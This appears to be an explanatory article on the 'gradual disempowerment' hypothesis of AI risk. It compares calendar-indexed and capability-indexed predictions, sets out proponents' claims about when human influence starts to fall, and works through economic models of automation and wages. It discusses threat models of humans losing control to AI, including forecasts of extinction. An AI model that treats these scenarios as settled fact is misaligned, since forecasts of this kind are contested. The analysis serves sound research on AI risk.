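# Capability-indexed and calendar-indexed predictions of human disempowerment by AI

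## Gradual disempowerment and two ways to say when it happens

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work people now do in them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Employers, ministries and audiences would each come to prefer AI to people, and together those choices would leave people with little say in how their societies run. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and published a conference version, *Position*, that July.

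Earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, such as new bioweapons, or with a misaligned system abruptly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a catastrophe could also come from small, steady improvements in AI, even if each system does what its designers intend. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but notes disagreement over how serious it is.

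### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and markets, and these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems in line with human preferences. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to work at all, and this need constrains them implicitly.
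3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of steering weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another. A company can turn wealth into influence over regulation, and favourable regulation into more wealth, so trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the rest.
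6. If the drift goes far enough, and above all if it happens in several systems together, people end up unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme they could not keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mainly on the idea of implicit steering. A government funded by income tax needs a working population, so it has a reason to keep that population healthy and educated even when no election is near. Kulveit and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a state that gets its revenue mainly from taxing AI profits has little incentive to secure representation for its citizens. Elections might well continue there, but rulers would have one less reason to respect the results.

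History offers some support. States have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, but they all still depended on human effort. That gave people some influence over them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also caused systems that failed to meet basic human needs to collapse eventually. The idea is hard to test because no society has ever done without human labour and thought, so nobody can compare societies with and without this dependence to see how much it protected people.

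Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice their disempowerment and still fail to stop it, because the pressures in one system spill into the others. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to sway both lawmakers and voters. Decision-makers who refused to replace people would eventually lose their positions to those who did. The argument is weaker where there is less competition, and courts presumably face less of it than shipping firms do.

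None of the six claims includes a date. The third is that people will lose influence if they are needed less, but it does not specify how far the need must fall before anyone could see the loss of influence. Proponents disagree about how early in the process the loss begins.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative, meaning that people's share of influence shrinks whatever happens to their standard of living, or absolute, meaning that they lose the means to secure what they need. Citizens of a state that lives on AI profits could be disempowered in the relative sense, because their government has little reason to listen to them, even if they are richer than their parents were. The end point of the sixth claim is absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer command the resources needed for even basic sustenance.

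A forecaster has to choose between the two, because evidence for one can look like evidence against the other. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the future of the US economy. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects workers to receive 45 percent of economic output in 2050, down from about 55.5 percent in 2025. In that scenario, the same economists expect the median household's income to rise, after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000. Someone who tracked only household income would miss the decline in workers' place in the economy that labour's share shows. Labour's share measures income, though, and is at best a rough sign of influence.

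Both forms concern whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, examines what it calls situational disempowerment, which happens to individual users in their dealings with an assistant. It treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but suggests that situational disempowerment could lead to it. Before people have to compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still nominally do it.

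### Calendar-indexed and capability-indexed predictions

A prediction of when an event will happen ties the event to some quantity, called the index variable. This is usually the date, and a prediction that something will happen by a stated date is calendar-indexed.

The index variable can also be a measure of AI itself, such as a score on a test of ability or the share of work that AI does. A capability-indexed prediction is a prediction that if AI reaches a stated level (the milestone), some effect will follow within a given time (the lag). For example, Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed of progress. Its author warns that changing the definition of a milestone can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful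 AI within a few years.

Climate scientists make a similar choice. In its *Technical Summary*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes many effects by the level of global warming at which they occur, such as 1.5°C or 2°C, regardless of the year the world reaches it. This works well for effects that respond quickly to warming, such as rainfall and sea ice area, but badly for ice sheets and sea level, which respond over centuries and depend on how long the warming took. Institutions may respond slowly to AI, as ice sheets do to warming, which is one reason a capability-indexed prediction needs a lag. The parallel is limited because AI capability has no agreed scale like degrees of warming.

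Two invented predictions, one capability-indexed and one calendar-indexed, show how the two kinds work. Both are about labour's share of US output falling below 45 percent.

- Calendar-indexed: labour's share will fall below 45 percent by the end of 2035.
- Capability-indexed: if AI reaches the "rapid" level, labour's share will fall below 45 percent within the five years after that.

The milestone is the "rapid" level in the survey by Karger and colleagues, at which AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. A task counts only once AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The level describes what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. On average, economists gave this level a 14 percent chance of arriving by 2030.

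Now suppose that it is January 2036 and that the statistics are in.

| What has happened | Calendar-indexed prediction | Capability-indexed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached the milestone in 2029, and labour's share fell below 45 percent in 2033 | True | True |
| AI reached the milestone in 2029, and labour's share is still 54 percent | False | False |
| AI reached the milestone in 2029, and labour's share fell below 45 percent only in 2035 | True | False, because the lag ended in 2034 |
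| AI reached the milestone in 2033, and labour's share is still 54 percent | False | Undecided, until 2038 at the latest |
| AI has not reached the milestone, and labour's share is still 54 percent | False | Undecided, with no end in sight |
| AI has not reached the milestone, but labour's share fell below 45 percent in 2034 | True | Undecided |

The calendar-indexed prediction can be judged true or false in every row, even the last, where something other than highly capable AI, perhaps a wave of mergers, may have lowered labour's share. In that case, a forecaster would be right for the wrong reason if they had assumed AI would cause the fall.

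The capability-indexed prediction is judged true or false in half of the rows. The others are marked "undecided" because AI never reaches the named capability, just as bettors call off a conditional bet and return the stakes if the condition is never met. Counting those rows as true, as elementary logic does for an "if" statement with an unmet condition, would let forecasters collect successes by naming milestones that AI never reaches.

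### Why the choice matters

The great merit of a date is that it arrives. Its drawback is that a dated prediction about the effects of AI mixes two questions, how fast AI will advance and what will follow when it does. Write E for the fall in labour's share by the end of 2035, and M for AI reaching the milestone by the end of 2030, early enough for the five-year lag to run its course. Then

P(E) = P(M) × P(E given M) + P(not M) × P(E given not M).

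Two forecasters might both think that the fall cannot happen without the milestone, which makes the last term zero. The first doubts that AI will advance quickly and gives M a 20 percent chance, but gives the fall a 50 percent chance if M happens. The second gives M an 80 percent chance, but gives the fall only a 12.5 percent chance if M happens. Both publish the same dated forecast of 10 percent for E, although they hold nearly opposite views of AI and its effects. If labour's share has not fallen by 2036, judging between them would also require knowing whether AI had reached the milestone.

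Karger and colleagues make the same point about economic forecasts in general, which they call joint forecasts about what AI can do and how it spreads through the economy. To separate the two, they asked each person to forecast the same quantities both with everything considered and on the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They then broke down the spread in the economists' answers by source. For growth in 2030, each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about four-fifths of the spread. Disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3 percent. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 39.7 and 0.2 percent.

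This result contradicts an earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025), which concluded that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. The result may also overstate the contrast, because each scenario bundled many abilities, from research to robotics, and two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations showed that people read the scenarios in much the same way. Their survey also asked about growth and jobs, not human influence. Still, if the debate over disempowerment resembles the one among economists, a dated prediction is a poor way to settle it, because its failure would leave the main disagreement unresolved.

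A capability-indexed prediction keeps the two questions separate. It covers what happens after AI reaches a milestone, but not how fast AI will advance. The prediction can't be tested until AI reaches the milestone, which may never happen. If the milestone is far off, the prediction is unlikely to be proved wrong soon, and if its holder moves the milestone whenever AI gets near it, the prediction can never be proved wrong. Philosophers of science call such a change ad hoc when its only justification is that it saves the theory. A capability-indexed prediction also provides no timetable for a legislature that has to decide this year whether to change how it taxes labour.

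Suppose ten years pass and the usual signs of human influence stay on their earlier trend. That might count against gradual disempowerment, against only some versions of it, or only against a guess about how fast AI would advance. Someone who ties the prediction to AI capabilities needs to word it so that it can fail. The reply that AI is not capable enough yet may be part of the theory in one decade and an excuse in the next, so there should also be a way to tell which it is. People can work out what each kind of prediction commits its holder to, and how to test it, without agreeing on whether disempowerment will happen.

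## When proponents say the process begins

Proponents of gradual disempowerment have described when people start to lose influence in different ways. Some of their statements concern the present, some a level of AI capability, some the amount of human work that AI has replaced, and a few name years. To compare them, it helps to ask what could not happen if each one were true.

### Claims that it has already begun

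David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the 2025 paper, described gradual disempowerment as "sort of happening in a few small ways already" in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. This claim can be checked now. It is false if AI has not yet reduced people's influence, and someone who makes it can't explain a lack of effects today by saying that AI is still too weak. The claim rules out little about the future, because small effects may stay small.

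The interview offers few clear examples. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked for the best cases of cultural disempowerment so far, Duvenaud pointed to OpenAI's attempt to retire its model GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users had formed intense relationships with the older model, and the company gave way when they protested. Duvenaud took this as a hint that people will come to demand resources for AI systems, but agreed that it was not disempowerment in itself, since the users wanted the model and got it.

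More boldly, *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, treats culture as where the whole process begins and says that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, all within a decade of deployment. The only work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is thin support for so large a claim. Even if the claim is right, changing how people vote does not necessarily make their votes count for less.

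The forum essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* gives the earliest starting point, suggesting that the decline in human influence "may have begun long before the arrival of AI". If so, AI would at most have accelerated it. The claim would also be harder to test, because a steady decline would fit it just as well as one that steepened once AI spread. A proponent who blames AI for any of the loss would have to predict that the decline steepens as AI spreads.

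In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the "decisive" view of AI catastrophe, in which a large, abrupt event does the damage, with an "accumulative" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation, gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Existing systems can cause these disruptions, so the build-up could already be under way, although Kasirzadeh gives no starting date. The hypothesis overlaps with gradual disempowerment but ends in the collapse of civilisation, whereas a society that disempowered humans might continue to function very well.

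The threshold in the accumulative hypothesis is a level of social fragility, not of AI capability, so years without a collapse are compatible with the hypothesis. A long run of serious AI disruptions that left institutions as resilient as before would contradict it. Testing for the collapse itself would require knowing where the threshold lies. Kasirzadeh leaves that to other work, but suggests that experts set the threshold using historical precedent and update it regularly. Regular updates suit a regulator who wants an early warning, but they are a problem for a forecaster because a threshold that moves after the fact can fit any outcome.

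### Claims that small advances are enough

Kulveit and colleagues open the conference version of their 2025 paper with the claim that "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities can undermine human influence", and their argument does not depend on any single transformative advance. They index their prediction to AI capability but do not name a level.

The claim that improvements in AI can reduce human influence is almost impossible to disprove, because "can" expresses only a possibility. Ten years of improvements with no loss of influence would not contradict it. A testable version would have to predict that improvements of a stated size usually reduce influence by a measurable amount within a stated time.

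"Incremental" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each small improvement in AI takes away a little human influence, or that small improvements add up to AI that can replace nearly everyone, and people lose most of their influence only then. Both meanings count as "gradual" because neither requires a sudden leap in AI, but they differ on how much influence people lose before AI can do most work. The abstract fits the first meaning better, since it describes human control weakening as AI "increasingly replaces human labor and cognition".

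### Claims that it begins when AI can do nearly everything

Duvenaud's main scenario in the interview starts much later. Wiblin asked how people would begin to lose power once AI had reached or passed the human level and researchers had largely solved the problem of making it follow its operators' goals. Duvenaud began with people "losing their jobs and becoming unemployable", then moved on to governments that no longer need their citizens. The starting point was Wiblin's, but Duvenaud accepted it and elsewhere gave a reason for it:

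- People who were still indispensable in some important roles would have little to fear even from a government of machines.
- People who were dispensable in every role would have much more to fear, even from a government of humans.

Duvenaud's evidence is that even very bad governments have had to keep most of their people alive. North Korea, for example, still has to feed its farmers and soldiers. On this account, much of people's protection comes from the last few roles that governments need them to fill, so the danger comes when governments no longer need people in those roles.

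Other statements have the same form. Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's authors, told Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, that "if AI gets capable enough, there won't be anything that only humans can do", and that much of what makes civilisation good for people would then be lost. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, restates the hypothesis as being about AI that out-competes people in "nearly all economic and societal functions". The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, a podcast episode from December 2025, place the process "after AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people.

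These claims would be false if AI reached that level and people kept their influence indefinitely. Most of them allow for an earlier loss. "If AI can do everything, people will lose influence" could be true even if people lose influence when AI can do only half of everything. Duvenaud's remark about indispensable roles is a stronger claim, because it implies that people are fairly safe until the last of those roles disappears.

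### The incremental and threshold readings

The hypothesis therefore has two versions. In the incremental version, people lose some influence as soon as AI replaces some of their work. In the threshold version, they lose little influence until AI replaces nearly all human cognitive work. The economic argument for a threshold is that the tasks AI can't do may limit progress on all the others, so the people who do those tasks stay valuable.

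Suppose r is the share of human work that AI has replaced and L is the share of human influence lost, both from 0 to 1. The simplest incremental reading is L = r. A threshold reading could be L = r¹⁰, where the exponent is arbitrary and only keeps the loss small until r is close to 1.

| Human work replaced | Influence lost on the incremental reading | Influence lost on the threshold reading |
|---|---|---|
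| 10% | 10% | Almost none |
| 30% | 30% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Influence is not really a single quantity, and the true curve could have many other shapes, but the example shows why early evidence can help distinguish the two readings. If AI's share of work rose from 10 to 30 percent and human influence did not change, the incremental reading would have wrongly predicted a loss of 20 percentage points, while the threshold reading would have predicted the result correctly. A loss of 20 points would instead count against the threshold reading. Both readings predict the same outcome once AI has replaced everyone, so evidence from that stage cannot show which was correct.

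If people's influence fell ten years after they lost the work, even the incremental reading would predict no change in influence for the first ten years, so a test of that reading needs a stated lag.

The two readings also differ on what would happen if AI stopped improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues and argues that such accounts all assume, openly or not, uninterrupted technological progress. The threshold reading requires progress to continue until AI can do nearly all work. If progress stopped halfway, people would keep most of their influence. The incremental reading requires less progress, because employers could keep replacing people with existing systems for years. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only a continuing supply of disruptions, which present systems might provide, so the criticism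 seems to apply less to it.

### Claims that the worst comes later still

Duvenaud expects life to look good for the average person just after AI takes over most work, with cheaper goods and much better services. There might then be "a long period where things are kind of OK", in which people have little power but live comfortably and face little pressure to give up more. The dangerous phase would begin after the machine economy had doubled enough times for a basic resource, perhaps land or energy, to become scarce again. People would then have to compete with machines for it. An acre that supports a few human families might come to seem a waste if it could instead run millions of digital minds.

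This claim is indexed to the size of the economy relative to its resources. Duvenaud does not say at what size scarcity would return, but he speaks of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. A thousandfold increase requires about ten doublings, which would take more than 230 years at 3 percent annual growth, or ten years if the economy doubled every year. The claim could therefore refer to the 2040s or the 23rd century, depending on the growth rate, which it does not specify.

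People in the comfortable period would be disempowered only in the relative sense, so even a century of luxury would not count against the claim. Duvenaud adds that people might lose the competition for political power before they lose the competition for land. This second prediction could be tested earlier, by checking whether governments still responded to what citizens wanted.

Wiblin doubted that the last phase would come, because by then people would probably have secured some share of the Earth by agreement, and machines could find far more land and energy in space. Duvenaud replied that such an agreement needs somebody who can make promises on behalf of everyone. Without that, whoever lived next to the human land would still have a reason to take it.

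### Claims with dates

The most detailed dated forecast comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has long worked on risks from many interacting AI systems. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2029 and divides the risk of human extinction into two parts.

- There is a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. Of this, 28 percentage points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
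- There is an additional 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to AGI "after it's developed", in a way that ends in extinction. Of this, 40 points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* on the forum LessWrong, Critch explains that the two parts do not overlap, because the second covers only futures in which people survive the first. If AGI is certain to arrive, those futures have a probability of 65 percent, and the gradual path has a 50/65 chance within them, or about 77 percent. This is close to a capability-indexed prediction that if AGI arrives and people keep control of the first systems, they will probably cede it later and die out.

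The published forecast uses both indexes: "after it's developed" refers to a capability, and "between 2030 and 2040" refers to the calendar. The two agree if AGI arrives around 2029. But if AGI arrives in 2038 and people are still in control in 2041, a forecaster who took the dates literally would count the 40-point part as a miss, while one who read the window as a lag of about ten years after AGI would have to wait until 2048 to judge it. Critch does not specify which reading applies.

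Even if AGI arrived on time, the forecast would be hard to score, because the predicted event is defined partly by its consequence. Nobody in 2040 could be sure that people had ceded control in a way that leads to extinction, and Critch expects the outcome to become inevitable well before it is complete. Statistics could track another part of the post's forecast. Critch expects industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, to flourish without people, while those that serve only living things, such as health care and farming, languish. If the second group did not decline in the decade after AGI, that would be evidence against the forecast.

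In the discussion, Critch puts the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 at about 85 percent, but the post attaches a date by 2050 to only 68 of those percentage points, 28 from the first part and 40 from the second. The chance of survival to 2050 is therefore about 15 percent according to the discussion and up to 32 percent according to the post. Survival would count against both forecasts, but less strongly against the post's.

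Duvenaud's date is 2100. When Wiblin asked for separate probabilities of a bad outcome from sudden and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave one figure for both, 70 to 80 percent. The bad outcome is a world in which "almost everything that I value has been destroyed", whether or not people are literally dead. If a future full of thriving competitors to humanity counted as good, Duvenaud would lower the figure to 5 or 10 percent. Both figures combine the two paths, so they don't show how likely Duvenaud thought the gradual one was.

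In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a response to a survey of experts on the future of AI, another of the paper's authors expects AI to overtake people in every kind of thinking "in roughly five years" unless the world changes course. The author thinks disempowerment and extinction could follow quickly or gradually, and that such an outcome may be more likely than not. If AI fell short of that level after five years, the response would have been wrong about how fast AI would advance, but its view of how AI affects human influence could still be right.

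### How one person can hold several of these views

Duvenaud has said that the process has begun in small ways, that it will start in earnest when AI reaches human level, that the worst may come much later, and that the chance of disaster by 2100 is 70 to 80 percent. Duvenaud also co-wrote the claim about incremental improvements. These statements are consistent because they concern different events. A few people could lose a little influence now, most people could lose most of theirs after AGI, and the survivors could run short of land long after that.

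Anyone testing "Duvenaud's prediction" therefore has to pick one of his statements. Finding no loss of influence today would refute the first but not the others. Duvenaud also considers a mixed future the most likely, in which people become somewhat disempowered and then a coup or a failure to control AI quickly finishes the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise expects that other disasters could strike earlier and faster, and regards gradual disempowerment as a danger even if those are avoided. A sudden takeover would make the prediction harder to test, because it would cut the gradual process short and nobody would find out how it would have ended.

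### Whether different mechanisms start at different times

A proponent can reasonably argue that the process has no single starting point. The hypothesis covers the economy, the state and culture, and people may lose influence over each for different reasons. Wages might not fall until AI can do nearly every job, while people might lose other kinds of influence much earlier.

Duvenaud's account of the state contains two examples. The first is the convoy of Canadian truckers who blocked the capital for weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic to protest a vaccine rule. Duvenaud notes that in future nobody will have a big truck to protest with. Self-driving trucks would bring that about even if humans kept every other job. The second is a society in which 30 or 40 percent of people have no work and a great deal of time for activism. Duvenaud thinks a state could not tolerate today's freedom to protest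 under those conditions and would restrict it. Both effects would arrive long before AI replaced nearly everyone, as expected under the incremental reading.

The process may have several starting points in culture, where Duvenaud describes three changes. The first began without AI. Societies with harmful customs no longer die out as they once did, because the world is richer and shares more of one culture. The second is already happening, as people absorb ideas from conversations with machines. Third, machines may also come to create culture largely among themselves, but that would require systems with lasting beliefs of their own. The teams of people and AI assistants that *Who's in Charge?* describes could also bring an early stage of the process to working life.

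Proponents disagree on the order of events. *Memetic Capture* puts culture first, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the 2025 paper, links the cultural danger to the end of human labour. In the past, a culture that left its people unproductive could not last, and the notes argue that this constraint will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete. If so, the constraint should hold for as long as economies need workers, whatever people watch or read.

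Different starting points make the hypothesis more plausible, but they also split it into several predictions, each of which needs its own milestone and lag. Someone who names the mechanisms only after seeing which indicators moved has not made a prediction. The mechanisms are also linked. *Memetic Capture* argues that a misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which then produces misaligned regulation of the economy. A proponent who accepts this chain and thinks the cultural stage began years ago should expect signs of it in politics before long, and should be willing to give a date by which they will appear.

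## Why effects might wait until AI replaces nearly all human work

The threshold reading predicts that AI can take over a great deal of work before people lose much influence, which is convenient for anyone who defends gradual disempowerment. It also has a basis in economics that is older than the hypothesis. In many models of production, output requires every task on a long list, so people who do the last few tasks that machines can't do become more valuable as machines take over the rest. These models describe wages and labour's share of income, and influence over states and culture may not change in the same way.

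### Why the last human tasks gain value

Tasks are complements when doing more of one, or doing it better, makes the others worth more. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, a product made in many steps is valuable only if every step goes well, so the contributions of the steps multiply instead of adding up. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, concludes that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises, but when they take over every step, demand for human work falls.

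*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's theory to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Suppose a lawyer divides ten hours equally between reviewing documents and planning strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the work is the product of the two qualities, 5 × 5 = 25. If software then reviews the documents as well as the lawyer did, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on strategy, and the value rises to 5 × 10 = 50. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can raise workers' income during partial automation, and it means that forecasts that only add up the tasks exposed to AI will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

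If clients don't want twice as much legal work, the firm could employ fewer lawyers. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, treats this as an open question that depends on demand. Gans also expects firms to adopt AI in discrete steps, because automating one task changes the return on automating another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about consecutive tasks in a workflow, where a firm can automate a whole chain at once. Either mechanism could produce a threshold within a single firm even if AI improved smoothly.

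Gans cautions that once full automation becomes credible, the employer has a better alternative to the worker, even if the worker's contribution is still growing. People could therefore lose bargaining power before AI replaces them, which fits poorly with the threshold reading.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend the idea to the whole US economy. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits output, even if the supply of all the others is infinite. They simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes explode, but only when machines take over the last weak links, around 2060. The simulations depend on estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each year. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates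 by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they themselves call the measurement heroic.

### Whether human work has an upper limit

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh ask what would happen to wages on the way to full automation. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each task. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity (the bounded case), machines reach it on some date and can then do everything, but if there is no maximum (the unbounded case), some tasks always remain for people.

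They simulated four scenarios, all starting from an economy in which workers receive about two-thirds of output.

- Business as usual: complexity is unbounded, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows at about 2 percent a year, and wages rise indefinitely.
- Baseline AGI: complexity is bounded, and full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before the 20 years are up.
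- Aggressive AGI: full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- Bout of automation: machines quickly take over a large part of all tasks but leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then begin to grow again around the ninth year, when the stock of machines has caught up.

Figure 1 in the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues is a simplified chart inspired by these simulations. It shows wages growing for a while and then collapsing before machines have taken over the last tasks, which roughly fits the threshold reading. The essay *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the chart to the baseline AGI scenario, one of several. Kulveit and colleagues call the chart a potential trajectory, but their paper doesn't mention that wages never collapse in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios and recover in another.

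A proponent who relies on the chart needs a reason to think that human work is bounded. Korinek and Suh's reason is that the human brain has finite computing power. They answer the usual objection, that technology keeps creating new kinds of work, by arguing that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people could do long before AI existed. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* adds that as long as people earn high wages for the tasks they have left, somebody can profit from automating those tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve as they accumulate data, full automation is inevitable in the long run if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, however little data the economy starts with.

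Societies might also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even after machines were technically able to do all work. Even an endless supply of human tasks would not guarantee this. When they added a resource in fixed supply to their model, such as land or minerals, and gave it a tenth of output, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, wages were no higher than the returns on machines that could replace the workers.

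### A worked example

A small version of Korinek and Suh's model shows where the threshold comes from. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. A machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do at all. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that if one task becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by only about half a percent. With that value, total output is the harmonic mean of the output of the separate tasks. Each automated task gets K/b machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers, so output is

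Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L].

In competitive markets, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. Labour's share of output is therefore (1 − b)²/L divided by the bracket, and the wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. In the table, L is 1. The number of machines grows as automation spreads in the first four rows and stays at ten in the last four.

| Tasks automated | Machines per worker | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
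|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 30.5 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 5,050 | 51% | 2,550 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 10 | 7.2 | 65% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 11% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 11 | 9% | 1 |

In the case where machines multiply, workers still receive half of output when machines do 99 percent of the tasks. When machines become able to do the last 1 percent, the wage falls from 2,550 to 1, because one more worker now adds only what one more machine would add. The owners of the 10,000 machines then receive almost all of the output. Someone tracking labour's share of output would have seen no warning of this change.

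In the economy where the number of machines stays at ten, wages and workers' share of output fall much earlier. Wages peak when machines do about 70 percent of the tasks, and by then workers' share of output has already fallen a lot. Both economies use the same formula and elasticity, and differ only in the supply of machines.

The formula also gives the number of machines the threshold requires. Labour's share stays at one half if the number of machines per worker equals (b/(1 − b))², which is 1 when machines do half the tasks, 81 at 90 percent and 9,801 at 99 percent. If the number drops to b/(1 − b), the wage falls to 1. If an economy stayed at 100 machines per worker while automation rose from 90 to 99 percent, the wage would drop from about 30 to almost 1, even though people still did 1 percent of the tasks. Korinek and Suh proved that, under standard assumptions about saving, actual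 wages must lie between two paths. On the lower path, the stock of machines never changes. On the upper path, investors immediately build every machine worth building.

People can check whether machines are multiplying fast enough to delay the effects. A hundredfold increase takes about 28 years at 18 percent annual growth, the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and more than 150 years at 3 percent. Computing has grown faster than either rate. Figures in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) imply that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has risen about another thousandfold since. Factories, power stations and robots have multiplied far more slowly. A late threshold is therefore more plausible for work that needs little besides computing. It is also more plausible if automation is slow, because sudden automation would outrun the supply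 of machines and reduce wages while people still had many tasks left.

### How far the result depends on the elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, labour's share in this model is 1 − b, however plentiful machines are. Automating another 1 percent of tasks therefore lowers that share by one percentage point, which is consistent with the incremental reading. The argument for a threshold in labour's share requires an elasticity well below 1.

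Jones and Tonetti cite an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour in the US. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate 0.92 for the US between 1954 and 2019, and 0.72, with a wide margin of error, for eleven other rich countries. Using 0.92 in the worked example, labour's share would be 12 percent at 90 percent automation and 1.5 percent at 99 percent, even if machines multiplied as in the first rows of the table. Both estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, including through further automation, so the elasticity between individual tasks is probably lower. But the range is wide enough to be consistent with both readings, so a proponent of the threshold reading should state which value they assume.

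### Higher pay and less leverage

Even with the elasticity at 0.92, the wage in the worked example would rise to about 10 at 90 percent automation and 142 at 99 percent. Workers would get richer while their share of the economy shrank, which fits the definition of relative disempowerment. A milder version of this may already have happened in the US. Autor and Kausik estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that caused it raised output by more than enough to compensate.

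Korinek and Suh's unbounded case contains the same possibility. With the values they use in their simulations, wages rise indefinitely if the remaining human tasks shrink by less than 18 percent a year, and stagnate at their lowest level if the tasks shrink faster. Between 9 and 18 percent a year, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share must tend towards zero. (Their proposition gives the limit as one, but the growth rates in the same proposition imply zero.)

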